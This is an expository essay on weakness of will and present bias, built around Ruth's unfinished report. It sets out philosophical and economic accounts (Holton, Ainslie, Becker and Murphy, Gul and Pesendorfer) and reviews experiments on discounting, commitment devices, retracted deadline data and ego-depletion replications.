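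Linking just two evenings can be enough to make Ruth write, even though she is no more patient than before. With the figures used earlier (a β of 0.4 and a δ of 1), scrolling is worth 5 to her at seven and writing is worth 4.2. Suppose she believes that whatever she does tonight she will also do on one similar evening next week. Seen from tonight, scrolling on that later evening is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 and writing is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. The totals are 7 for scrolling and 7.8 for writing, so she writes.

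It is hard to believe that later choices depend on this one. Holton points out that the smoker must believe both that he will quit if he resists this cigarette and that he won't quit if he smokes it. The first belief is doubtful because refusing one cigarette is easy and refusing them for weeks is hard. The second is doubtful because many people quit only after several failed attempts. Ruth could likewise tell herself that tonight is an exception, and she might be right. Holton also objects that keeping a resolution usually feels like a struggle, whereas on Ainslie's account people are simply acting on the stronger of two desires.

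### What people call weakness of will

Holton claims that ordinary people use "weakness of will" to mean breaking a resolution. To test this, Mele asked university students to define the term. About 15% mentioned doing something one believes one shouldn't, and only one student mentioned breaking a decision or resolution. Mele then described Joe, who thinks it would be best to give up smoking on New Year's Eve but never decides to. Joe breaks no resolution, yet 80% agreed that he "displays some weakness of will". But when Mele asked other students whether Joe displayed no weakness of will, only 58% disagreed.

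In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Joshua May and Richard Holton criticise both the story and the question. Joe says he will have to psych himself up to decide, so readers may think he has resolved to make the decision and failed. The question is also too weak, because readers who agree that he shows *some* weakness of will are agreeing to very little.

They ran their own experiments, in which people read one story each and rated their agreement that the character showed weakness of will, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first experiment had 97 participants. In one story, a dieter who thinks he should avoid doughnuts and has resolved to do so eats several. In another, a Victorian wife thinks an affair would be a mistake but plans one and has it. In a third, a boy who has promised his mother not to play football decides to play anyway, then loses his nerve. In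 the last, another wife has an affair that she neither disapproves of nor resolved to avoid. The second experiment, with 274 participants, used four versions of a story about Carl, whose doctor has advised him not to skydive.

| What the character acts against | Average rating, four different stories | Average rating, skydiving stories |
|---|---|---|
| Both judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
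| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Acting against a judgement and breaking a resolution each raised people's ratings of weakness of will, but neither alone made most people confident that someone had shown it. May and Holton concluded that the ordinary idea of weakness of will has no strict definition. People apply it more readily to cases that have more of its typical features.

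The skydiving ratings were lower throughout, and May and Holton suspected that this was because skydiving isn't morally bad. In a third experiment, 117 students read about Phil, who resolves to stay in and read, and thinks he should, but gives in when his friends invite him out. The ratings averaged about 5 if the friends were going for pizza and a film, and about 5.6 if they were likely to get drunk and pick fights with immigrant children. People therefore seem readier to see weakness in bad behaviour, although the difference was only just statistically significant. This can't fully explain the skydiving results, because Phil scored 5.23 for abandoning his French homework to watch a film, which isn't very bad, while Carl scored only 4.01 for jumping against his judgement and his resolution. Perhaps people think jumping out of a plane is too brave to count as weak.

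Carl's average also hides a split. The most common rating was 6, but a sizeable group gave him a 2. *Is a bad will a weak will?* (2018) may help explain such splits. The researchers gave people similar stories along with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, and concluded that intuitive and reflective people have different concepts of weakness of will.

### Can akrasia be rational?

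Davidson thought akrasia was always irrational, because akratic people do what they think they have less reason to do. Alison McIntyre questioned this in 1990, using the example of Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, because Jim is Miss Watson's property. When he has the chance, he can't bring himself to do it. Huck's judgement was supposed to take everything into account, but it left out his friendship with Jim, among much else. McIntyre argued that people can respond to good reasons that they fail to recognise when they deliberate.

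In 2000, Nomy Arpaly made the same case with the example of Emily, a chemistry student who quits her doctorate on impulse. Emily's talents don't suit chemistry, and the students who are thriving are very different from her. Quitting conflicts with her belief that she ought to continue, but it fits far more of her other beliefs and desires. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," Arpaly wrote, so it has no special authority over the rest.

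Traditional philosophers can accept that Emily was right to quit and still say that her reasoning was defective, because she weighed her reasons, reached a conclusion and then ignored it. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that staying would have been more rational. Robert Audi's view seems to handle both points better. He holds that acting against one's judgement always counts somewhat against an action's rationality, but that other considerations can outweigh it.

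McIntyre later gave more weight to how people reason. In 2006 she argued that anyone who gives in to the kind of desire a resolution was meant to defeat has failed to manage themselves, but isn't necessarily irrational. She also noticed that if akrasia is the worst kind of irrationality, people can seem to become more rational by making up an excuse. Ruth, for example, is no longer akratic if she convinces herself at eight o'clock that she writes better in the mornings. McIntyre thought this was backwards, because someone who gives in but stays clear about what they ought to be doing has achieved something, if only a modest one.

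### Akrasia or a quick change of mind?

All these arguments depend on the assumption that people sometimes keep their better judgement while acting against it. A sceptic can say that Ruth changes her mind when she picks up the phone and changes it back when she puts it down. Ainslie's work suggests that people's preferences reverse as a reward gets close. Their judgements may reverse at the same time, which would explain Ruth's changes of mind.

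Tenenbaum answers with the case of a divorce lawyer who knows scandalous stories about a famous client. She knows that repeating them would be unfair and could end her career, and she has often resisted. At a party where everyone is gossiping, she tells one and immediately regrets it. If she had changed her mind, she would have dropped a well-founded, stable judgement for reasons she could easily see were bad, then returned to it a moment later, with no new information either time. Those changes of mind would be at least as irrational as acting against her judgement, and they make for a more complicated explanation. Tenenbaum is more doubtful about Huck, because his feelings and actions are as good a guide to what he really thought as his musings about property.

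Tenenbaum's argument makes akrasia the better explanation of the lawyer's behaviour, but people's judgements sometimes shift for bad reasons and then shift back. Karniol and Miller's tempted children seem to have reassessed the sweets without learning anything new about them. To find out which happened to Ruth, someone would have to measure her judgement before, during and after the temptation. If she rated writing above scrolling at lunch, below it at quarter past eight and above it again at midnight, she changed her mind, but if she rated writing higher all three times, she was akratic. The people in Figner's brain-stimulation experiment fit the second pattern, though they were in a laboratory and the stimulation helped produce the effect.

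Ratings alone wouldn't satisfy Hare, who could say that Ruth was only repeating what other people think. Her other choices at the time would be harder to dismiss. Suppose her flatmate offers to take the phone away until ten. If Ruth has decided that scrolling is better, we would expect her to refuse. If she has spent an hour failing to put the phone down and hands it over with relief, she probably thought all along that she should be writing. Her advice to a colleague with the same deadline would also be useful evidence, since she wouldn't be the one giving up the phone.

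A researcher who asks Ruth at quarter past eight whether she ought to be writing may put the thought into her head. Diary studies of temptation, which ask people about their desires during the day, run the same risk, which makes it harder to count how often people act against their judgement. The risk is less of a problem for showing that people ever do so. If Ruth answers yes, means it and goes on scrolling, she is akratic from then on, even if she hadn't thought about the report until someone asked.

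## The view that choices show what people want

If Ruth handed her phone to her flatmate with relief, that would be good evidence that she thought she should be writing, partly because handing it over is a choice. Economists have long preferred evidence from choices to what people say about themselves. Under their principle of revealed preference, Ruth's four hours of scrolling show what she wanted, and an observer who thinks she fell short has probably misunderstood what her options were or what she wanted.

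Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to explain what consumers buy without assuming anything about the utility they get from it. Someone who buys one basket of groceries when another would have cost no more reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's main requirement, now called the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, is that this person never buys the second basket when they could afford the first. If someone's choices meet this requirement whatever options they have, an observer can rank the options in an order that reproduces every choice. A social media platform relies on much the same principle when it infers what people want from their clicks.

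One reason to trust choices over statements is that people can make statements without giving anything up. Ruth loses an evening's work by scrolling, but she loses nothing by saying that the report matters more to her. Statements also vary with the circumstances. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that when people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give more weight to whatever has their attention at the time. Anyone who distrusts Ruth's choices because they depend on when she makes them may have to distrust her statements too.

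### Has Ruth really changed her mind?

Ruth's choices at lunch and at seven conflict only if she had the same options both times. The economist Michael Bacharach argued that decision theory can't determine which options count as the same. At lunch Ruth pictured herself writing with a clear head, but by seven she was exhausted from a full day's work. Writing while exhausted may be a different option, which she never chose.

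Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that this defence can go too far. If every feature of a decision counts as part of the options, no option ever appears in two decisions. Choices then never conflict, but they also show nothing about what the person would want on another occasion. Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking whether a feature would remain if somebody else made the decision. If Ruth's flatmate decided for her, Ruth would be just as tired while she wrote, so her tiredness is part of the option. But Ruth would no longer be choosing at seven, so the time at which she chooses is not part of the option. She may have made no mistake if she switched because she was more tired than she had expected, but her choices really do conflict if she switched only because it was seven o'clock.

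### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, applied the standard theory to the behaviour that seems to fit it worst. They call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. By this definition, people can be addicted to work, television or religion as well as heroin. Past consumption builds up a stock of habit, *S*, which fades over time. If someone consumes *c* and a fraction *d* of the stock fades, the stock changes by *c* − *dS*. A rational smoker knows this and adds the future damage to health and earnings to the shop price of each cigarette.

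Suppose a fifth of Ruth's scrolling habit, *S*, fades each week and that, given her tastes, the best number of hours for her to scroll is 0.3*S* − 5. If *S* is 50, she scrolls for 10 hours, which replaces what fades. If *S* is 60, she scrolls for 13 hours while only 12 fade, so the habit grows. If *S* is 40, she scrolls for 7 hours while 8 fade, so the habit shrinks until she stops. A stressful month that moves her from 40 to 60 could therefore leave her with a lasting habit, even though her tastes haven't changed and she has planned every hour. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped when they came home, but many didn't.

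Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, but argue that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently larger than the short-term drawbacks. They see failed attempts to quit as experiments with different methods.

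Becker and Murphy's theory predicts that addicts look ahead. They cite an estimate that, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, cigarette consumption per person was down by 34%. A stricter test is whether smokers react to future prices. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that earlier evidence of this was very fragile. They then found that consumption dropped after American states passed tax increases but before the increases took effect.

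That is good evidence against the view that smokers ignore the future, but it doesn't rule out present bias. Someone with a β of 0.75 still gives next year's prices three quarters of the weight they would otherwise have. The theory can also explain why Ruth reaches for the phone in the evening, but not why she planned to write, unless the afternoon was more stressful than she expected. It assumes that people discount exponentially, so if she had known her own habit, she would have planned at lunch to spend the evening scrolling.

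### Wishing the phone weren't there

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain temptation without assuming that anyone's preferences change. In their example, someone who wants a vegetarian lunch picks a restaurant that serves no hamburgers. In the standard theory this would be pointless, because people can ignore any dish they don't want. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that ignoring a tempting dish takes effort. They give a menu *A* the value

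*U*(*A*) = max(*u* + *v*) − max *v*,

where each maximum is taken over the options on the menu. Here *u* is how good an option is when it is the only one, and *v* is how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The cost of self-control is the difference in *v* between the most tempting option and the one they choose.

Let *u* be 9 for writing and 5 for scrolling, the planner's totals from earlier, and suppose writing isn't tempting at all.

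| Temptation of the phone (*v*) | Value of an evening without it | Value of an evening with both options | Value of an evening with only the phone | Choice when both are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 5 | Writes |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 | Writes, with effort |
| 6 | 9 | 5 | 5 | Scrolls |

When the temptation is 3, Ruth writes, because 9 is more than 5 + 3. But resisting lowers the value of her evening by 3, so she would leave the phone at the office if doing that lowered it by less than 3. When the temptation is 6, she scrolls, because 5 + 6 is more than 9. She makes no effort to resist, and her evening is worth 5.

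Even in that last case she hasn't made a mistake. Resisting would have taken 6 from her and left her with 3, so giving in was better once the phone was there. When she says at eight that she ought to be writing, she may mean only that she would rather have had an evening without the phone. An observer can confirm this without taking her word for it, by seeing how much she will pay to avoid the temptation.

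Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, report that in settings with finitely many options and dates, their model accounts for the behaviour that models of changing preferences predict. The two approaches can still lead to different conclusions about welfare. If Ruth is a series of selves with different preferences, removing the phone helps one self and hurts another. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she has one set of preferences, and removing the phone makes her better off.

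But the people in this model know how tempting they will find things. Ruth planned at lunch to write with the phone beside her. If she had known that its temptation would be 6, she would have left it at the office as long as the inconvenience was below 4. The model therefore fits people who leave their phones behind better than it fits Ruth, who seems to have misjudged how tempted she would be.

### Whose preferences are the true ones?

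Many behavioural economists say that choices like Ruth's are mistakes, and try to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that these economists picture each person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody has observed this agent's preferences, and no psychological theory explains why they would be consistent.

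"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" tests the idea that people have true preferences hidden by their limitations. Its example is Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. The paper imagines a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit will do him and how much he will enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better, he can follow his inclination towards whatever is at the front without making any error of reasoning. His choices would then depend on the display just as Joe's do, so removing Joe's limitations wouldn't reveal a hidden preference.

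Real choices raise the same problem. In one experiment, students who were given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong. Some mistakes are much clearer. When energy companies sell identical power under complicated tariffs, customers who overpay have chosen badly, because nobody disputes that the same power is better at a lower price.

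Ruth's failure to find the shared folder is like choosing the wrong tariff, because finding it would have given her much the same report for less work. Her scrolling is more like the mug example, because her choice at lunch conflicts with her choice at seven and there is no outside standard for saying which is better. An observer who treats the lunchtime choice as what she really wants is therefore making their own judgment.

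One answer is that the true preferences belong to slow thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that slow thinking probably evolved to support fast thinking, so there is no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes instead that purified preferences can rest on structural rationality, roughly how a person's attitudes fit together, so no inner agent has to do any reasoning. This avoids the doubtful psychology but doesn't obviously settle what the mug is worth, since students could make their answers consistent at either price.

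The objection is weaker at eight o'clock, when Ruth herself thinks she ought to be writing. Her own judgement conflicts with her choice, so an observer doesn't have to imagine an ideal Ruth to find the conflict. Infante and colleagues could still say that this judgement depends on its context as much as the choice does.

### Leaving some questions open

Bernheim and Rangel try to judge welfare without looking for true preferences. They count *x* as better than *y* for a person if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If the person sometimes chooses *x* and sometimes *y* when both are available, neither counts as better. These rankings can't be circular. If *a* were better than *b*, *b* better than *c*, and *c* better than *a*, the person could never choose anything from a menu of all three, but they have to choose something.

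Bernheim and Rangel first set aside choices in which people misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Their choice to step out doesn't show that they wanted to be run over. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from a brain scan, a test of what the person knew, or the person's own account. To learn what would have been better, the observer also needs other choices that the person made with a proper understanding.

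The criterion works well for the folder. Ruth didn't know that she could update an old report, so her choice to start from scratch doesn't count against updating. If she always picks the old report when she knows about it, missing it was a mistake. But she understood her options when she picked up the phone. She chose writing at lunch and scrolling at seven, so by this criterion neither was better.

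### The case for the long view

Economists who want a firmer answer often use the long-run criterion, which judges a person's life using δ and ignores β. Scrolling is then worth 5 and writing 9, so Ruth's evening was a mistake that left her 4 worse off. The choice of criterion also affects policy. In Becker and Murphy's theory, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to other people. According to Rasmusen (2012), Gruber and Kőszegi instead assumed hyperbolic discounting and judged welfare from the viewpoint of the smoker's earliest self, so a tax could also benefit smokers.

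One argument for the long view is that Ruth ranks writing first at every moment until the evening arrives. Bernheim and Rangel reply that the result depends on whether one counts moments or decisions. People may make most of their decisions about phones with a phone in their hand, so counting decisions would favour the short view. Even a view that a person rarely holds may also be the wisest one.

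Another argument is that Ruth thinks more clearly at lunch because she isn't yet tempted. But people may also think about a distant reward too abstractly, and appreciate it properly only when it is close. Asking Ruth which of her choices should count doesn't help, because she would have to answer before the evening, while the reward is still distant.

Bernheim and Rangel do give the long-run criterion some support. They prove that if only decisions people settle all at once count, the best ways to spread spending over time are those that look best at the first moment. People can change their first-day spending only on that day, so no later choice can contradict what they preferred then. Those preferences discount everything later by the same β, so they are close to the long-run criterion if the first period is short. However, the proof doesn't resolve Ruth's case. Her two possible evenings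 are identical until seven, so she could choose between them at lunch or at seven, and the two choices would still conflict.

At midnight Ruth says that the evening was a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel could use her statement if she meant that she had overlooked something, but she hadn't overlooked anything about the phone. If only other choices can show that a choice was a mistake, her regret adds no evidence beyond her choices at lunch and at seven. A person's better judgement can be wrong too, but if it also counts as evidence, Ruth probably did make a mistake at eight, even if she would do the same every evening.

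## Is the gap a miscalculation or a conflict of wants?

Ruth may have picked up her phone at seven because she misjudged how an evening of scrolling compares with a finished report. Or she may have compared the two correctly and still wanted the phone more at that moment. Limited thinking explains the first case, and present bias and akrasia explain the second.

If people fail to choose what is best because thinking is hard, they should make similar mistakes in any problem that needs the same thinking, even when nothing in it is tempting. They should choose better when someone helps them with the calculations. They also have no reason to restrict their later choices, since a person who may have miscalculated will want to be able to correct the mistake.

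If people fall short because what they want now conflicts with what they want for later, help with calculation should make little difference, and people who foresee the conflict should be willing to pay to prevent it. Theorists who believe there is no gap disagree about whether anyone would pay to have fewer options. Becker and Murphy's addict, whose preferences are consistent over time, never would, but Gul and Pesendorfer's vegetarian would, to avoid the effort of resisting a hamburger.

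### Discounting without any delay

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested the first explanation by removing the waiting from a standard experiment on impatience. In the usual version, people choose, row by row, between, say, $50 in twelve months and a smaller sum today. The smaller sum changes by $2 each row, and the row where a person switches from one option to the other shows roughly what the delayed $50 is worth to them.

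In the matching version, people chose between a smaller sum and "$50 shrunk 12 times". Each shrinking left 96% of the previous amount, so the correct value is 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64, and anyone who gave a different value risked losing money. The experimenters immediately paid whatever remained, so neither impatience nor temptation could affect the answer. Five hundred people completed 18 lists of each type, in random order.

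People undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times. Suppose someone says that $50 shrunk once is worth $44, when it is worth $48, and that $50 shrunk 84 times is worth $10, when it is worth $1.62. The first answer implies a loss of 12% per step and the second a loss of less than 2%. If the steps were months, this person would look very impatient about the next month and patient about the next seven years. This is the hyperbolic pattern that many economists have explained by present bias.

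With real delays, the yearly discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the matching task, it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve extra steps, which is 86% as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ formula to the matching task, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also got a β of 0.85, which would normally count as substantial present bias, even though the task involved no delays.

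People who gave higher values in one task tended to give higher values in the other, with a correlation of 0.34. That is high for this field, but answers to one task account for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

The choices about delay were hypothetical, which might have made people careless. But another 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers, each valid for one week, and those who doubted their own answers again showed the hyperbolic pattern more strongly. In a third group, of 645 people, the researchers compared the answers that people were sure of and repeated when asked again with the rest. Impatience fell with delay only a tenth as much in the sure, repeated answers. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, also found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.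 People who suspect they have miscalculated have more reason to follow such advice than people who simply want the money sooner.

Some present bias remained when the researchers compared equal waits that started now and months later, much as Halevy had. A person who handles long waits badly should make the same error for both waits, but people's implied yearly discount rate was about 4 points lower when both payments were in the future. In the matching task, the equivalent change raised the rate by about 4 points. People's doubt about their answers made no difference to the present bias measured this way, and harder arithmetic did not increase it.

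The experiment is therefore strong evidence against inferring present bias from the shape of a discount curve, at least for money. It is much weaker evidence against the experiments on work. The Berkeley students who put off copying Greek letters had faced the same exchange rates a week earlier, so the calculation was no harder on the day. Ruth's calculation was also no harder at seven than at lunch.

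### Complexity or confusion?

Ryan Oprea had already used the same idea to study risk. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the leading description of how people choose between gambles. It predicts that people overvalue a small chance of winning a prize and undervalue a large chance.

Oprea showed people 100 imaginary boxes. In one gamble, ten boxes contained $25 and the rest were empty, and the person would receive the contents of one chosen at random. In the riskless version, the person would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain. On average, people overvalued and undervalued the riskless versions in much the same way as the gambles. Oprea concluded in 2024 that the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth largely explains behaviour that economists had attributed to feelings about risk.

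In a comment, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiment in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* mostly measured confusion. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who made no errors mostly valued the riskless boxes correctly and the gambles as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn reports on the research-methods blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

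Confusion alone can produce the pattern, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of risk or complexity. People who pick a number between $0 and $25 at random will say $12.50 on average. That is $10 more than ten full boxes are worth and $10 less than ninety are worth, so careless answers look like the ones prospect theory predicts.

Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the task, and that people made fewer errors as they went along. He also shows that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors on those questions, the average valuation of the riskless boxes still departs from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and so do about three quarters of the individual valuation mistakes. People who make these mistakes with riskless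 boxes also tend to make them with gambles.

Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, answers that the average describes almost nobody. For the riskless version of ten boxes, only about 3% of the people without comprehension errors gave an answer close to the average. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because the scale has far more room above $2.50 than below it, so random answers would also lean in the direction Oprea describes. People who answer carelessly in one task probably do so in the other too, which would explain the correlation.

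Later evidence also favours the critics. In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn (2025) reports that 55% of people tested with Oprea's method put a lower value on ninety boxes of $25 than on ten, and that these people's random choices produced most of the odd results. George Wu used simple choices, such as $2.50 for certain or a 10% chance of $25, where random answers only push the results towards an even split. People took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the choice involved a gamble, but showed no such difference in the riskless version.

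The experiment on delay is open to the same objection, because it used similar lists. Someone who switches at a random row between $2 and $50 will value the $50 at about $26 on average, which is too low if the $50 shrinks once and much too high if it shrinks 84 times. But this weakens the experiment's main conclusion less, because people's answers produced a β of 0.85 without any present bias, whether they found the sums hard or stopped concentrating. The objection matters more for the claim that impatience in daily life is mostly miscalculation, because people may concentrate much better on their own savings than on a list on a screen.

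### Paying to have fewer options

A commitment device, which restricts or penalises a person's own later choices, is useful only to someone who expects to choose differently from what they want now. In the earlier example, with a β of 0.4, an evening of writing was worth 3.6 to Ruth at lunch and an evening of scrolling was worth 2. If she knows that she will scroll, she should be willing to give up as much as 1.6 to lock the phone away, but if she expects to write, she should give up nothing. If she merely isn't sure which is better, she should keep the phone and decide later.

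Paying for commitment is therefore good evidence that a person foresees a conflict of wants. Refusing to pay is only weak evidence that there is no conflict, because naive people have one without knowing it.

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this with a bank in the Philippines in the early 2000s. They offered 710 customers a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date the customer had chosen or until the balance reached a chosen amount. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, but 28% opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account, including those who declined it, than in a control group. Women who were more impatient about money now than about money in six months were more likely to open an account. The researchers had identified these women by asking them to choose between an earlier and a later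 payment, then moving both payments further into the future. Of the ways to measure this kind of impatience, this one seems least affected by difficult arithmetic.

Fewer people sign up when they could lose their own money. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered Filipino smokers an account whose balance would go to charity unless they passed a urine test for nicotine after six months. 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who didn't. If the whole difference came from those who signed, about a quarter of them stopped because of the contract.

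Royer, Stehr and Sydnor paid workers at a large American company to use the gym for a month, then let some of them stake their own money on continuing (*Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*). About 12% of those given the option took it. The payments alone had modest lasting effects at best, but the group that was also offered the commitment was still exercising more several years later.

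These contracts can work even for people who have no conflict of wants, since a fine makes skipping the gym more expensive for anyone. People's willingness to sign is therefore better evidence about the cause of the gap than the contracts' effects are. But that willingness depends heavily on the price. When the Berkeley students could commit to their earlier plans for free, 59% did, while only 9% would give up 25 cents to do so.

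Some people will give up a substantial amount of money to commit themselves in advance. Frank Schilbach offered rickshaw drivers in Chennai a choice between unconditional payments and payments that depended on arriving sober. About half chose the sobriety payments when these could never be worth more than the unconditional ones. Roughly a third still chose them when it meant giving up about a tenth of a day's income. A miscalculation about drink does not easily explain this, because a driver who thought he would choose well on the day could take the larger unconditional payment and stay sober anyway.

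People who foresee a conflict may still underestimate it. Suppose Ruth expects her β at seven to be 0.45. Writing would then be worth 1 + 0.45 × 8 = 4.6 to her, against 5 for scrolling, so a fine of 0.5 for scrolling should be enough to make her write. But at seven her β is 0.4, and writing is worth only 4.2. Scrolling is worth 4.5 even after the fine, so she scrolls and pays it. Anett John found something similar when she let savers in the Philippines choose their own savings plans and their own penalties for missing payments, and more than half defaulted.

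### Commitments to exercise less

Until recently, the best-known evidence that people restrict their own future choices was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, in which students set their own deadlines for proofreading. Many chose early deadlines with fines for lateness, although they could have left all the work until the last day. The students who set their own deadlines did better than those with only a final deadline, but worse than those given evenly spaced deadlines by the researchers.

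Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated the experiment with 124 people. About nine in ten of those who could set their own binding deadlines did so. But deadlines, whoever set them, made no detectable difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Fewer than half the participants finished all three tasks.

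The original data are no longer usable. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) found, among other oddities, that 18 of the 20 students with only a final deadline had each corrected exactly as many errors as another student in each of the three documents. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. The journal retracted the paper in September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he isn't sure how this happened. Wertenbroch, who asked for the retraction, notes that people's demand for deadlines replicated, though the benefit of deadlines didn't.

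But nine in ten is suspiciously high. If most people had foreseen a conflict, they would probably have set deadlines that helped. Many may have filled in dates that looked sensible.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) devised a way to measure how much of this demand is real. They asked 1,248 gym members whether they would rather have $80 for certain or a contract that paid $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. They also offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if the member went fewer than a set number of times. Someone who fears skipping the gym may want the first contract but has no reason to want the second.

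About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. Hardly anyone can need both in the same month, so these people may have misread the offer, answered carelessly or liked the sound of having a goal. Accepting a contract also had little to do with how much present bias people showed in a separate task, or how much they expected of themselves. After receiving information that made them more aware of their own present bias, fewer people wanted a contract, although the theory predicts that more would.

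The contracts to go more often did raise attendance, but Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering them left people worse off on balance. They also estimated that paying people for each visit could raise attendance just as much at a lower cost to society.

Accepting a free commitment is therefore weak evidence of a conflict. Unless a study also offers the opposite contract, we can't tell how many participants would have accepted any contract. The Chennai drivers provide much better evidence, because people who give up a tenth of a day's income are less likely to be answering at random. The evidence from the savings customers falls in between, since they gave up access to their money and the women who did so tended to have shown present bias beforehand.

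### Does self-control run out?

Some psychologists have argued that people lose these conflicts because willpower tires with use, like a muscle. Roy Baumeister called this ego depletion. Ruth has spent all day answering emails, staying polite and ignoring her phone, so by seven she may have little self-control left, even though she still thinks she should write.

In a 1998 experiment, Baumeister and three colleagues sat hungry students in front of freshly baked chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. Some could eat only the radishes. Everyone then tried a puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for students who ate the chocolate and 21 for students who had seen no food.

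In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of the idea and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who has just used self-control will do worse on the next task than someone who hasn't about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But selective publication had probably inflated the average effect.

Hagger then led a replication in which 23 laboratories used the same procedure and stated their analysis in advance. Participants pressed a key when a word containing an "e" appeared on a screen. In the tiring version, they had to hold back if the "e" was near another vowel. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with him on the theory, objected that this wasn't a good way to tire people's self-control. Vohs led a larger replication with procedures that specialists had helped to choose. A third team, led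 by Junhua Dang, tired people with the Stroop task and then measured how well they could avoid looking at a flash on the screen.

| Preregistered replication | Laboratories | Participants | Effect in standard deviations | How often the tired person does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |

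Only Dang's result was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it rose to 0.16 without participants who seemed to have answered at random. Self-control may therefore weaken slightly after a few minutes of use, but far less than the early studies suggested. These sessions were short, so they don't rule out a larger effect after a full working day.

The failure of ego depletion removes one explanation of how people lose a conflict of wants, but it doesn't show that they have no conflict. Even at nine in the morning, when she is fresh, Ruth can want the phone more than she thinks she should. Richard Holton used the early depletion experiments to support his view that willpower is a separate ability, and that view now has less evidence behind it. A large effect wouldn't have settled whether the gap is a miscalculation or a conflict, because tired people are also worse at arithmetic and could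 have given up on the puzzle after misjudging their chances of solving it.

### An experiment that could decide it

The experiments on delay provide the strongest evidence on this question, but mainly for choices about money. They show that miscalculation is the better explanation for why discount curves look hyperbolic, but they mostly don't explain why people reverse their plans about work and drinking. The commitment studies favour a conflict of wants for the minority who will accept a real loss to commit themselves. The depletion studies provide little support for either explanation.

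A better test would combine the methods of Enke's and Carrera's teams. People could decide on Monday how much dull work to do on Thursday, when a film they want to see will be available in the same room, and then choose again on Thursday. A random half would get help with both decisions, such as a table showing the hours and pay for each option, an example to work through and plenty of time. On Monday, everyone would also say how much they would pay to have the film taken away on Thursday, and how much for a limit on the work they could do.

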